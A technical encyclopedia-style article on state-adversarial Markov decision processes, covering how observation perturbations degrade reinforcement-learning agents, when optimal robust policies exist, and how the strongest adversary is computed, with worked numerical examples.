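# State-adversarial Markov decision processes: finding policies that withstand perturbed observations, and how far training falls short of the best one

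## The model: an agent that acts on altered observations

A state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions while an adversary alters what the agent observes. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model with the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading of its position. The reading is slightly wrong, so a route that would be safe from the reported position runs into a wall from the car's real one. The defining feature of the model is that the adversary changes what the agent observes but not the true state, and the next state still depends on the true one.

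The model grew out of research on attacks against trained agents. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, altered the screen images that reached agents playing Atari games. In many cases, a shift of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, and Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, tried adversarial training, the standard remedy from image classification, in which the learner trains on attacked inputs. Both reported gains, but only against a weak one-step attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested agents trained with Behzadan and Munir's method against a ten-step attack, the agents scored −21 at Pong, the lowest possible score. The SA-MDP was an attempt to supply the theory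 that this use of adversarial training lacked.

### Decisions, returns and policies

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts, (S, A, R, p, γ). S is the set of states, where a state contains everything about the present that affects what happens next, and A is the set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the return is the discounted sum of all rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that most solution algorithms need more computation as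 1/(1 − γ) grows, which happens as γ approaches 1.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. In general, a policy may depend on the whole history. A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation and does not change over time (Grand-Clément and most of the literature call this "stationary"). The value function V(s) is the expected return from following a policy starting in state s. In an ordinary MDP, a single deterministic memoryless policy is best from every starting state, but this is not always true in an SA-MDP.

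In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights, written θ. Policy-gradient training runs the current policy and uses the recorded states, actions and rewards to estimate which small change in θ would raise the expected return fastest. It makes that change and repeats the process. This makes actions more probable when they lead to better outcomes than expected. Many versions train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value function, which serves as the expected outcome. Some also limit the size of each change so that the new action probabilities stay close to the old ones.

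### How far two action distributions differ

An altered observation harms the agent only if it changes what the agent does. Much of the theory therefore compares the action probabilities at the true state with those at the state the adversary shows. Take a car with two actions, brake and drive on. At its true position the policy brakes with probability 0.9; at a neighbouring position, which the adversary might report instead, it brakes with probability 0.6. Call the two distributions P and Q. Their total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

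TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)| = ½ (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3.

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of actions, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For a deterministic policy, it is 0 if the false observation leads to the same action and 1 if it leads to a different one.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs ratios of probabilities instead:

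KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226.

The order matters. Swapping the distributions gives KL(Q ‖ P) ≈ 0.311 in the example, and KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite if Q rules out an action that P allows. The two measures satisfy TV ≤ √(KL/2), which in the example gives 0.3 ≤ 0.336. Zhang and colleagues use this inequality because total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, whereas KL has a simple formula for the Gaussian (bell-curve) policies common in robot control. If the Gaussian's spread does not depend on the state, KL is half the squared distance between the two average actions, measured in units of that spread. The factor ½ in total variation matters when comparing constants across papers. Zhang and colleagues drop it in their lemma on Gaussian policies but keep it in the proof of their main bound, so the distance in the lemma is twice the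 one defined above.

### The definition

An SA-MDP is a tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ), which adds B to the parts of an ordinary MDP. For each state s, the perturbation set B(s) contains the states that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one state ν(s) from B(s). At each step, the adversary observes the true state s and shows the agent only ν(s). The agent draws an action a from π(· | ν(s)). The environment then draws the next state s′ from p(· | s, a) and gives the reward R(s, a, s′). The altered observation affects the next state and the reward only through the action.

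Suppose the car is 2 metres from the wall and its receiver can err by up to 1 metre. B(s) then contains every position from 1 to 3 metres from the wall. The adversary reports 3 metres. The agent drives 2 metres forward, which would have been safe from 3 metres away, and the car hits the wall.

Without some limit on B(s), the problem can become trivial, because an agent that may be shown anything learns nothing from its observations. In practice, B(s) is usually a ball of radius ε around s, and ε is called the adversary's budget. Most related work uses the L∞ norm, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), so every coordinate of the observation may shift by up to ε. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) also allows the L2 norm, which limits the overall length of the shift, so a large change in one coordinate leaves less room for changes in the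 others. On Atari screens, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255, which is one brightness level of an ordinary digital image. The definition doesn't require B(s) to be a ball, and a large radius doesn't by itself make an attack strong. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that defences built on diffusion models, a type of generative model, can weaken ball-limited attacks even when ε is large.

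A policy's natural return is its expected return when observations are true. Its strongest adversary is the rule ν that minimises its expected return, and its robust return is that minimum. Each ball contains the true state, so the adversary can always leave the observation unchanged, and the robust return never exceeds the natural return. The inner problem is to find the strongest adversary for a fixed policy. The outer problem is to find the policy with the highest robust return, and it contains the inner problem because each candidate policy has its own strongest adversary.

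### What the adversary may do

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary is deterministic, memoryless and unchanging, and that it knows the agent's policy. Some of these assumptions limit the model much more than others.

Requiring the adversary to be deterministic excludes random ones, such as the attacker in Behzadan and Munir's training experiments, who altered each frame with a fixed probability. This does not weaken the worst case, because against any fixed memoryless policy, at least one of the strongest adversaries is deterministic. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) allows a random adversary, and the worst case is the same.

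Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary has no memory, so its alteration cannot depend on earlier frames. They list Kos and Song's work among the attacks that satisfy this assumption, but only some of it does. One variant altered a frame only when the agent's own value estimate for that frame was high, which requires no memory. Another computed an alteration on every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between, which requires memory and worked as well as computing a new alteration each time. The assumption also excludes limits across time, such as a cap on the number of altered frames or on how fast the alteration may change. Memory may help the adversary against an agent that also has memory, but not against a memoryless one. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption for both the adversary and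 the agent.

An unchanging adversary returns the same altered observation whenever the same state recurs. This assumption excludes attackers who improve while the agent is in use or whose attacks depend on the time. The argument for it is that a deployed policy's weights are fixed, so an attack computed from those weights and the current state is fixed too. Zhang and colleagues leave adversaries that have memory or vary over time to future work.

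The strongest assumption, and one that works against the agent, is that the adversary knows π when it chooses ν, so keeping the policy secret offers no protection. Real attackers often know less, and the robust return is a lower bound on the agent's return against them. Huang and colleagues computed alterations on one trained policy and used them against another. These still lowered scores in most games, but the effect shrank as the attacker knew less. The strongest adversary must also know more than the early attacks required. Huang and colleagues' method needs only the network's weights and pushes the agent away from the action it currently prefers. To minimize the return over a whole run, an adversary must take into account where each action leads and what reward it earns.

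### A policy and an adversary merge into one policy

Hold both π and ν fixed. The value V(s) then satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and the value of the state that follows:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | ν(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The false state ν(s) appears only in the policy, while the transitions and rewards depend on the true state s. Let μ(a | s) = π(a | ν(s)) be the policy that acts in state s as π would act in state ν(s). Substituting μ into the equation gives the Bellman equation of μ in the ordinary MDP, with no adversary. The pair π and ν is therefore equivalent to the single policy μ, and the standard results on evaluating policies apply to it unchanged.

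For example, suppose a car is either left or right of the middle of its lane. Steering back towards the middle earns 1, steering away earns 0, and the next position is left or right with equal chance whatever the car does. A policy that steers the correct way with probability 0.9 in both positions has a natural return of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 when γ = 0.9. If the adversary swaps the two positions in the policy's observations, the merged policy steers correctly with probability 0.1, and the return drops to 1. A policy that steers either way with probability 0.5 in both positions earns 5 with or without the adversary, because the swap doesn't change its action distribution. The total variation distance between the action distributions in the two positions is 0.8 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

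The merging holds for one pair of π and ν at a time. If the designer changes π, the strongest ν generally changes too, and so does the merged policy. The designer also has less freedom than in an ordinary MDP, because π must use the same action distribution in every true state where the adversary shows the observation ŝ.

### Three models that look similar

Readers easily confuse the SA-MDP with robust MDPs, partially observable MDPs and two-player Markov games, which also describe decisions under uncertainty or opposition.

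| Model | Source of trouble | What the agent sees | The agent's problem once the trouble is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MDP | Transition probabilities vary within a set | The true state | An ordinary MDP |
| Partially observable MDP | Observations are noisy by a fixed law | A random signal of the state | No change: the law is fixed already |
| Two-player Markov game | An opponent's moves affect the true state | The true state | An ordinary MDP |
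| SA-MDP | An adversary alters observations within B(s) | A state that the adversary picks from B(s) | A partially observable MDP |

In a robust MDP, the agent driving the car knows where it is but not how slippery the road is. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a robust MDP as an MDP with a set of possible transition functions, and scores a policy by its worst expected return over that set. This suits changes in physical constants such as mass or length. Researchers commonly assume that the set decomposes state by state, a property called rectangularity. Adaptations of the classical algorithms can then compute optimal policies efficiently, as Grand-Clément explains. The perturbation sets of an SA-MDP also decompose state by state, but this does not make optimal policies as easy to compute. In a robust MDP the agent sees the true state and can choose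 its actions separately for each one, whereas false observations in an SA-MDP can prevent it from doing so.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds to the ordinary MDP a set of observations and a table of probabilities p(o | s) for seeing observation o in state s. This table does not depend on the agent's policy. If a car's receiver has purely random errors, the car can average ten readings to get closer to the truth, but averaging does not help against an adversary that makes all ten err in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that an agent facing one fixed adversary faces a POMDP. But the strongest adversary depends on the policy, so no single table of observation probabilities describes it.

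*Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) studies Markov games in which two agents with directly opposed goals share an environment, and in its example the best policy is random. Both agents see the true state, and the opponent's moves can change it. In an SA-MDP, only the adversary sees the true state, and it can change only the agent's observation. Kaplowitz and colleagues instead use games with one-sided information, and they prove that every SA-MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum game of this type. They split each time step in two. In the first half, the adversary picks an observation while the agent makes a dummy move. In the second, the agent acts while the adversary makes a dummy move. With a discount factor of √γ per half-step and rewards multiplied by 1/√γ, the game gives exactly the original return.

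## When does a best robust policy exist?

The adversary can produce the same observation in several true states, so the agent's response to it may suit one of those states and be wrong in the others. A policy change that raises the return from one starting state can therefore lower the return from another.

"Best robust policy" can mean two things. A policy is best in every state if no other policy has a higher robust return from any starting state, and best on average if it has the highest expected robust return over a given distribution of starting states. In an ordinary MDP the difference hardly matters, because some policy is best in every state and therefore best on average for every distribution. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that an SA-MDP may have no memoryless policy that is best in every state. The policies discussed below are all memoryless.

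### A three-state example

The proof uses an environment with three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. Action A1 stays in the current state, and action A2 moves to the next state in the cycle S1 → S2 → S3 → S1. The agent earns 1 for leaving S1, for staying in S2 and for staying in S3. Every other move earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, which makes 100 the highest possible return. The adversary may show any of the three states in place of any other. (The table of transitions and rewards in the paper's appendix contains slips: it attaches two of the three rewards to moves that its own transition probabilities rule out. The environment described here reproduces the returns that Zhang and colleagues computed.)

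Without an adversary, the best policy plays A2 in S1 and A1 in S2 and S3, and it earns 100 from every state. Its robust return is 0 from every state, because an adversary can make the agent choose actions that earn nothing. When the agent is in S1, the adversary shows it S2, so it plays A1 and stays. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the adversary shows it S1, so it plays A2 and moves on.

If the agent ignores its observations and flips a fair coin at every step, it earns 0.5 per step on average, because one of the two actions earns 1 in each state. Its expected return is therefore 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 from every state. As in the lane example, the adversary cannot lower this return.

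A biased coin does better. Let the agent play A1 with probability p and A2 with probability q = 1 − p, whatever it observes. Its returns from the three states satisfy

V₁ = pγV₁ + q(1 + γV₂)
V₂ = p(1 + γV₂) + qγV₃
V₃ = p(1 + γV₃) + qγV₁.

For p = 0.98 the solution is about (52.4, 77.9, 67.7), which beats the fair coin from all three states. An agent with this policy takes 50 steps on average to leave S1 and earns nothing until it does. It then spends about 50 steps in S2 and another 50 in S3, earning 1 at almost every step.

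| Policy | Robust return from S1 | From S2 | From S3 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A1 with probability 0.90 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| A1 with probability 0.98 | 52.4 | 77.9 | 67.7 | 66.0 |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |

In this environment, we need to consider only policies that ignore the observation, because for every policy π, one of them does at least as well from all three states. If the adversary shows S1 at every step, an agent following π acts in every state as π acts on seeing S1. The robust return of π is therefore at most the return of the policy that always acts that way. A single number p describes such a policy, so the outer problem for this environment reduces to choosing p.

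### Randomising can be necessary

In an ordinary MDP, for every random policy there is a deterministic one that does at least as well from every state. Zhang and colleagues use the three-state example to prove that this is not always true in SA-MDPs (Theorem 3).

The environment has 2³ = 8 deterministic policies. Six of them play A1 on some observations and A2 on others, so the adversary can always show an observation that leads to the wrong action, and their robust return is 0 from every state. Of the other two, "always A1" earns 0 from S1, and "always A2" earns less than 34 from every state. Choosing between A1 and A2 with a fair coin earns 50 from every state, so no deterministic policy matches it from every state.

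The theorem allows a deterministic policy to do better from some states, and "always A1" does beat the fair coin from S2 and S3. From S1, however, a memoryless policy must randomise to achieve the highest possible robust return. A coin with p ≈ 0.90 achieves this maximum of about 60.7, while the best deterministic policy gets 33.7.

In an ordinary MDP, one can replace a random choice in a state with whichever of its actions has the better outcome, without changing the choice in any other state. This usual argument for deterministic policies fails in the example because the adversary can produce the same observation in S1, S2 and S3, so the replacement applies in all three. The random policy gains in S1 by sometimes leaving, but loses in S2 and S3, where it also sometimes leaves.

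### No policy need be best in every state

Allowing random policies does not restore a policy that is best in every state. This is Theorem 4, and the same example proves it.

No policy is best in every state. A policy that is best from S2 must earn at least 100 from there, because "always A1" does. A return of 100 requires a reward at every step, and in S2 only A1 earns a reward. The adversary may show any observation in S2, so the policy must play A1 with certainty on every observation. That policy is "always A1", which is not best from S1 because it earns 0 there and the fair coin earns 50.

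The same conflict appears when several agents act together. In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) studied teams in which each agent has its own adversary. An SA-MDP is the case with one agent. They gave an example with two agents and two states in which no policy is best from both states. The pair earns 1 in the first state if their actions match, and 1 in the second if they differ. Matching actions move the pair to the other state, and different actions keep it in place. With γ = 0.99, a pair that always chooses different actions earns 0 from the first state and 100 from the second. A pair that always matches earns 50.25 and 49.75, and a pair that chooses at random earns 50 from both. If the pair matches in one state and differs in the other, its adversaries can reduce its return to 0.

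### Best on average over the starting states

Han and colleagues responded by changing the goal. They weight each starting state s by its probability ρ(s) and look for the policy that maximises

Σ_s ρ(s) V̄_π(s),

where V̄_π(s) is the robust return of π from s. They call a policy that attains the maximum a robust agent policy, and they prove that one always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite.

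Their proof uses three standard theorems of analysis, which can be applied to a single agent as follows. For a fixed adversary, the expected reward at step t varies continuously with the policy's action probabilities, and after discounting it is at most γᵗ times the largest possible reward. These bounds have a finite sum, so the discounted sum of rewards converges uniformly (the Weierstrass M-test) and is continuous in the policy (the uniform limit theorem). With finitely many states, the adversary has finitely many deterministic rules, and the minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous. The weighted robust return is therefore continuous on the set of memoryless policies. That set is closed and bounded, so the return attains a maximum (the extreme value theorem).

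This argument is consistent with Theorem 4. It shows that the robust returns from S1 and S2 each have a maximum, but different policies attain them. The best policy therefore depends on the weights, which determine how much of one return to give up for the other. In the three-state example, adding the three equations gives V₁ + V₂ + V₃ = 100(1 + p). If the agent is equally likely to start in each state, the best choice is therefore p = 1, or "always A1", which averages 66.7 although it earns nothing in runs that start in S1. If every run starts in S1, the best choice is p ≈ 0.90. If half the runs start in S1 and the rest are split equally between S2 and S3, it is p ≈ 0.95, with an average of about 63.6.

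A designer must therefore know where runs begin. In an ordinary MDP, a wrong guess does no harm because one policy is best from every starting state. In an SA-MDP, if the designer assumes that all starting states are equally likely but the agent starts in S1, the return is 0 when 60.7 was possible. The best policy may also stop being best during a run. An agent that starts in S1 with p ≈ 0.90 would do better to switch to p = 1 once it reaches S2, but only an agent with memory can switch.

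Knowing that a best robust policy exists also doesn't provide a way to compute it. Han and colleagues trained agents and adversaries together by gradient steps. In a navigation task, their agents averaged a return of −401 under the adversaries from this training, compared with −516 for the best of three earlier methods. Both numbers are returns under one trained attack, so the comparison doesn't measure how close the agents came to the maximum.

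### The intrinsic SA-MDP

A group at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences took the opposite course. They kept the stricter goal, a policy that is best in every state, and looked for conditions under which one exists. Their condition uses the optimal action values of the ordinary MDP. Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after, without an adversary. The optimal actions in s are those that maximise Q\*(s, a). The intrinsic neighbourhood of s contains the states in B(s) that have the same optimal actions as s:

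B\*(s) = {ŝ ∈ B(s) : argmax_a Q\*(ŝ, a) = argmax_a Q\*(s, a)}.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that B\*(s) = B(s) for every state, so that no allowed alteration changes the optimal action. The paper calls this the consistency assumption of policy. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the same idea into a model called the intrinsic SA-MDP, in which the adversary may only show states from B\*(s).

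Under either version, the best policy of the ordinary MDP is also the best robust policy, in every state. Let π\* be a deterministic policy that always plays an optimal action for the state it observes. Suppose the true state is s and the adversary shows ŝ. The agent plays an optimal action for ŝ, which by assumption is also optimal in s. So under any allowed adversary, π\* acts optimally in every true state, and its return equals the optimal return of the ordinary MDP. No policy can have a higher robust return, because a policy's robust return never exceeds its natural return.

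The existence of a best robust policy therefore depends almost entirely on this assumption. In the three-state example, the optimal action is A2 in S1 and A1 in S2 and S3. An adversary restricted to the intrinsic neighbourhoods can no longer make S1 look like another state, or another state look like S1. It can only swap S2 and S3, which share the same optimal action, so the ordinary best policy again earns 100 from every state. The restriction removes exactly the false observations on which Theorems 3 and 4 depend, and it also rules out the GPS error that sends the car into the wall.

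The 2024 assumption is a condition on the environment, and it can be false for a given task and budget. The 2025 existence theorem restricts the adversary instead, and the definition of B\* guarantees that it holds for every MDP with finitely many actions. One must then check whether the adversary in a given application keeps to B\*(s). An attacker who can shift every sensor reading by ε has no reason to avoid the shifts that change the optimal action, since those do the most damage.

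The proof also works under a weaker condition, that for each observation, some action is optimal in every true state from which the adversary can produce that observation. The agent can then play that action, even if it is not optimal in the observed state. This condition is also necessary for a policy to keep the full ordinary return from every state under attack, because if no action is optimal in all of those true states, any response to the observation is wrong in at least one of them.

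Li and colleagues take a longer route to the theorem. They define an operator that updates a table of action values Q on the assumption that the adversary will interfere at the next step:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E_s′ [ min over ŝ ∈ B(s′) of Q(s′, argmax_a′ Q(ŝ, a′)) ].

The agent chooses the action that looks best in the false state ŝ, and the adversary chooses ŝ so that this action is as bad as possible in the true state s′. They optimise different quantities, so this is a small bi-level problem rather than an ordinary minimax problem. Li and colleagues prove that Q\* is a fixed point of T in the intrinsic SA-MDP, but they also show that T is not a contraction, so repeated updates need not converge to Q\*. When rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state, at a rate measured by L, they can guarantee only that the updates end within 2γεL/(1 − γ) of Q\*, which is 198εL for γ =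 0.99.

### How often the optimal action changes

The argument for using the intrinsic SA-MDP as a general model depends on the claim that violations of its assumption are rare, but in one simple example a tenth of all states violate it. The state is a number between −1 and 1, and the optimal action is "left" below 0 and "right" above 0. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can move the observation across 0 whenever the true state is within 0.1 of it. These states cover a length of 0.2 out of 2.

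Li and colleagues support the claim with a theorem about where violations can occur. Suppose a state s is a violation, meaning that some state within ε of s has different optimal actions. Then either a state within ε of s has several equally good actions (a tie), or the optimal action changes somewhere near s without a tie. In the second case Q\* must jump where the action changes, because if Q\* were continuous there, the leading action would stay ahead a little further. Every violating state therefore lies within ε of a tie or of a jump in Q\*. Li and colleagues then argue that ties hardly ever occur in complex tasks and that jumps form a set of measure zero (no length, area or volume). They conclude that the violating states have a volume of order εᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10, εᵈ is one ten-billionth.

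The containment result is useful, but εᵈ does not follow from it in general. Suppose the states fill a solid box, Q\* is continuous, and different actions are uniquely optimal in different parts of the box. The optimal action must change along any path from one part to another, and because Q\* is continuous, actions must tie where it changes. The ties therefore separate the parts. A single point can separate two parts of a line, but it takes at least a curve in a plane and a surface of at least d − 1 dimensions in d dimensions. The states within ε of such a surface fill a volume proportional to ε, however large d is.

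The appendix proves the εᵈ bound only for continuous Q\* and a finite number of tied states. In two or more dimensions, finitely many points cannot divide a box into separate regions, so the bound covers only tasks in which the same action is optimal everywhere outside those points. In such tasks the agent doesn't need observations. The same is true in any dimension if we treat the set of ties as empty, as the appendix suggests for complex tasks. Jumps in Q\* raise a similar problem, because even when the jumps themselves occupy no volume, as at the edge of a cliff, the states within a fixed distance of them do.

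Violations don't become rarer in high dimensions either. If the state has ten coordinates between −1 and 1, and the optimal action switches when the first coordinate changes sign, a tenth of the states still violate the assumption at ε = 0.1. If it switches when any of the ten changes sign, and the adversary can shift each of them by 0.1, the share is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An example that Li and colleagues' 2024 paper uses to prove a different theorem also has violations of order ε. Even when the agent's estimate of Q\* is almost exact at every state, an ε-sized alteration can mislead it in a set of states of length about 2ε.

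The share of violating states is also a poor guide to how much the agent loses. In the earlier example of the line from −1 to 1, if each new state is drawn uniformly at random regardless of the agent's action, and the agent earns 1 for each correct action, the best natural return with γ = 0.99 is 100. An agent that follows the sign of its observation errs under attack only when the true state is within 0.1 of 0, so its average robust return is 90. No policy has a higher average, because for any s between 0 and 0.2, the states s and s − 0.2 require opposite actions, and the adversary can produce the observation s − 0.1 in both.

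Even this mild violation means no policy is best in every state. From the true state 0.05, the highest possible robust return is 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1, and a policy that goes right on every observation above −0.1 attains it. From −0.05 the maximum is also 90.1, attained by the mirror image of that policy. No policy attains both, because both states can produce the observation 0 but require opposite actions. This conflict reduces the return by at most one reward out of about 90.

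If a wrong action also ends the run, the same tenth of the states violates the assumption, but the average robust return v of the sign-following agent now satisfies v = 0.9(1 + 0.99v), which gives about 8.3. The argument from paired states again shows that no policy has a higher average robust return. The natural return is still 100. How much a violation lowers the robust return therefore depends on what a wrong action leads to. It also depends on how often the agent visits the states where the assumption fails. For example, an agent that balances a pole by pushing left or right may spend most of its time in a small region of such states, because the correct push changes direction close to the upright position.

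### Evidence from trained agents

The experimental support for the assumption comes mainly from Atari games. Li and colleagues show frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner next to altered versions that differ by at most 1/255, or one brightness level, per pixel. The ball, cars and trucks are in the same places, so the optimal action is the same. This argument is stronger than the volume bound, and it fits the weaker condition above. Two frames with the ball in different places usually differ by many brightness levels at the ball's pixels, so changing each pixel by at most one level cannot turn both into the same image. A policy that recovers the original frame from each altered one could, in principle, perform as well with the adversary as without it.

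Li and colleagues also trained agents on four Atari games, using a method that targets the largest error in the agent's value estimates rather than the average error. In BankHeist, their agent scored 1,350 with true observations and 1,348 under a ten-step gradient attack, while an ordinary agent fell from 1,317 to 22. In RoadRunner, their agent scored 49,500 with true observations and 48,230 under attack, while the ordinary agent fell from 41,492 to 0. Bounds on the network's outputs guaranteed that no allowed alteration could change their agent's preferred action in about 97% of frames in BankHeist and 95% in RoadRunner. The closeness of the two scores depends partly on the training method, since a variant that searched for alterations differently lost 13% of its RoadRunner score under the same attack.

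These results make a large trade-off between natural and robust return unlikely in these games at this budget. They don't test the assumption directly, because nobody knows Q\* for RoadRunner, and a stable preferred action need not be the optimal one. The scores under attack also come from only one particular attack, so the true robust returns may be lower.

The argument from Atari frames doesn't carry over to robot control, where the agent observes joint angles and velocities, and a slightly different reading usually describes another possible state of the robot. The existence theorem also requires a finite set of actions, while simulated robots choose forces from a continuous range. If the optimal force grows in proportion to the robot's tilt, every change in the tilt changes the optimal action, so B\*(s) contains only s and an intrinsic adversary couldn't change the observation. A small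 error in the force may reduce the reward only slightly, so the best natural policy can still be nearly the best robust one, but proving this requires a bound on the lost reward, which the existence theorem doesn't provide.

Results on the MuJoCo robot simulator are mixed. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained agents with several settings per robot and tested each agent against six attacks. With the setting that held up best against the most damaging attack, the agent for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had a return of 5,053 without an attack and 4,860 under that attack. The returns fell from 3,566 to 1,990 for the one-legged Hopper and from 4,901 to 3,197 for the four-legged Ant. The losses for Hopper and Ant don't support the assumption, but they don't refute it either, because training may have missed a better policy.

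In a later paper from the same group, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) take the existence result as given and describe realising it in practice as an open problem. They compared ordinary policy-gradient training with worst-case policy optimisation, which trains the policy against an approximation of its strongest adversary. On HalfCheetah, worst-case training raised the return under the most damaging attack from −213 to 1,079, but the return without an attack fell from 5,048 to 1,412. They attribute the fall to the training process, on the grounds that the two objectives have the same best policy.

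That inference depends on the assumption. The attacks in these experiments range over whole balls of radius ε, and no one could confine them to the intrinsic neighbourhoods without knowing Q\*. Some of the lost return might therefore be unavoidable under any training method. For HalfCheetah, the evidence favours the paper's explanation, because the agent with returns of 5,053 and 4,860 faced the same six types of attack at the same budget. Unless a stronger attack would greatly reduce that agent's return, most of the fall to 1,412 was avoidable. For Hopper and Ant, the published returns do not show how much of the gap comes from training and how much from true states that look alike under attack but require different actions.

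## The inner problem: finding the strongest adversary

For a fixed memoryless policy, finding the strongest adversary is no harder in principle than solving an ordinary MDP. If there are few enough states to list, a computer can find that adversary exactly. With neural networks and continuous states, researchers have to search for it, and a search that misses it makes the policy look more robust than it is.

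### The adversary faces an ordinary MDP

Once π is fixed, choosing which state ŝ to show in each true state s is a decision problem of its own. Zhang and colleagues turned this observation into a lemma in 2020 (Lemma 1). The adversary's MDP has the same states and discount factor as the original one, and its actions in state s are the members of B(s). If the adversary shows ŝ, the next state is s′ with probability

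p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a),

and the adversary receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A policy for this MDP is a rule for altering observations, and the best such policy is the strongest adversary.

The proof lets the adversary name any state as its action, but gives it a large negative reward C for naming one outside B(s). If the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, any C below −100 is enough, because an adversary that stays within B(s) loses at most 100 over a whole run, which is less than the penalty for a single choice outside it.

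The standard results on MDPs now apply to the adversary. With finitely many states, there is a deterministic, memoryless adversary that is strongest from every starting state. The agent may have no single policy that is best from every starting state, as the three-state example showed, because unlike the adversary it cannot choose separately in each true state.

### Computing the robust return in sweeps

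An SA-MDP with 100 states and five allowed observations in each has 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic adversaries, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Fortunately, one can take the minimum one state at a time, because what the adversary shows now affects the later rewards only through the next state. Given a table V of values, a sweep replaces it with

(LV)(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

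The table of robust returns is the only table that a sweep leaves unchanged. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeated sweeps converge to it from any starting table, because L is a contraction (Theorem 2). Suppose two tables V and W differ by at most d in every state. For a given ŝ, replacing V with W changes the sum by at most γd, because the values enter the sum as a probability-weighted average multiplied by γ. The minimum over ŝ therefore also changes by at most γd, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Reducing the error to a thousandth of its initial size takes at most 66 sweeps for γ = 0.9 and 688 for γ = 0.99.

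For example, a car can be on an open road, in a bend or in a ditch. Driving fast earns 3 and driving slowly earns 2. On the open road, driving fast takes the car to the bend, and driving slowly keeps it on the open road. In the bend, driving slowly returns it to the open road, but driving fast puts it in the ditch, where it earns nothing for the rest of the run. The policy drives fast when it observes the open road and slowly when it observes the bend. With γ = 0.9, its natural return is 25.3 from the open road and 24.7 from the bend. The adversary may show either of these states in place of the other, but it cannot hide the ditch.

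All values start at 0, so only the next reward counts in the first sweep. In both states the adversary shows the bend, because the car then earns 2 instead of 3, and both values become 2. In the second sweep, when the car is in the bend, showing it the bend gives 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 and showing it the open road gives 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3, so the adversary switches to showing the open road. When the car is on the open road, showing it the bend gives 3.8 and showing it the open road gives 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8, so the adversary still shows the bend.

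| Sweep | Best to show on the open road | New value | Best to show in the bend | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bend | 2 | Bend | 2 |
| 2 | Bend | 3.8 | Open road | 3 |
| 3 | Bend | 5.42 | Open road | 3 |
| 4 | Open road | 5.7 | Open road | 3 |
| 5 | Open road | 5.7 | Open road | 3 |

The values stop changing after the fourth sweep. (Zhang and colleagues' algorithm overwrites each value as soon as it computes the new one, and reaches the same result.) The strongest adversary shows the car its true state on the open road, so that the car reaches the bend at speed, and alters the observation only at the bend. The robust return from the open road is 5.7, less than a quarter of the natural return.

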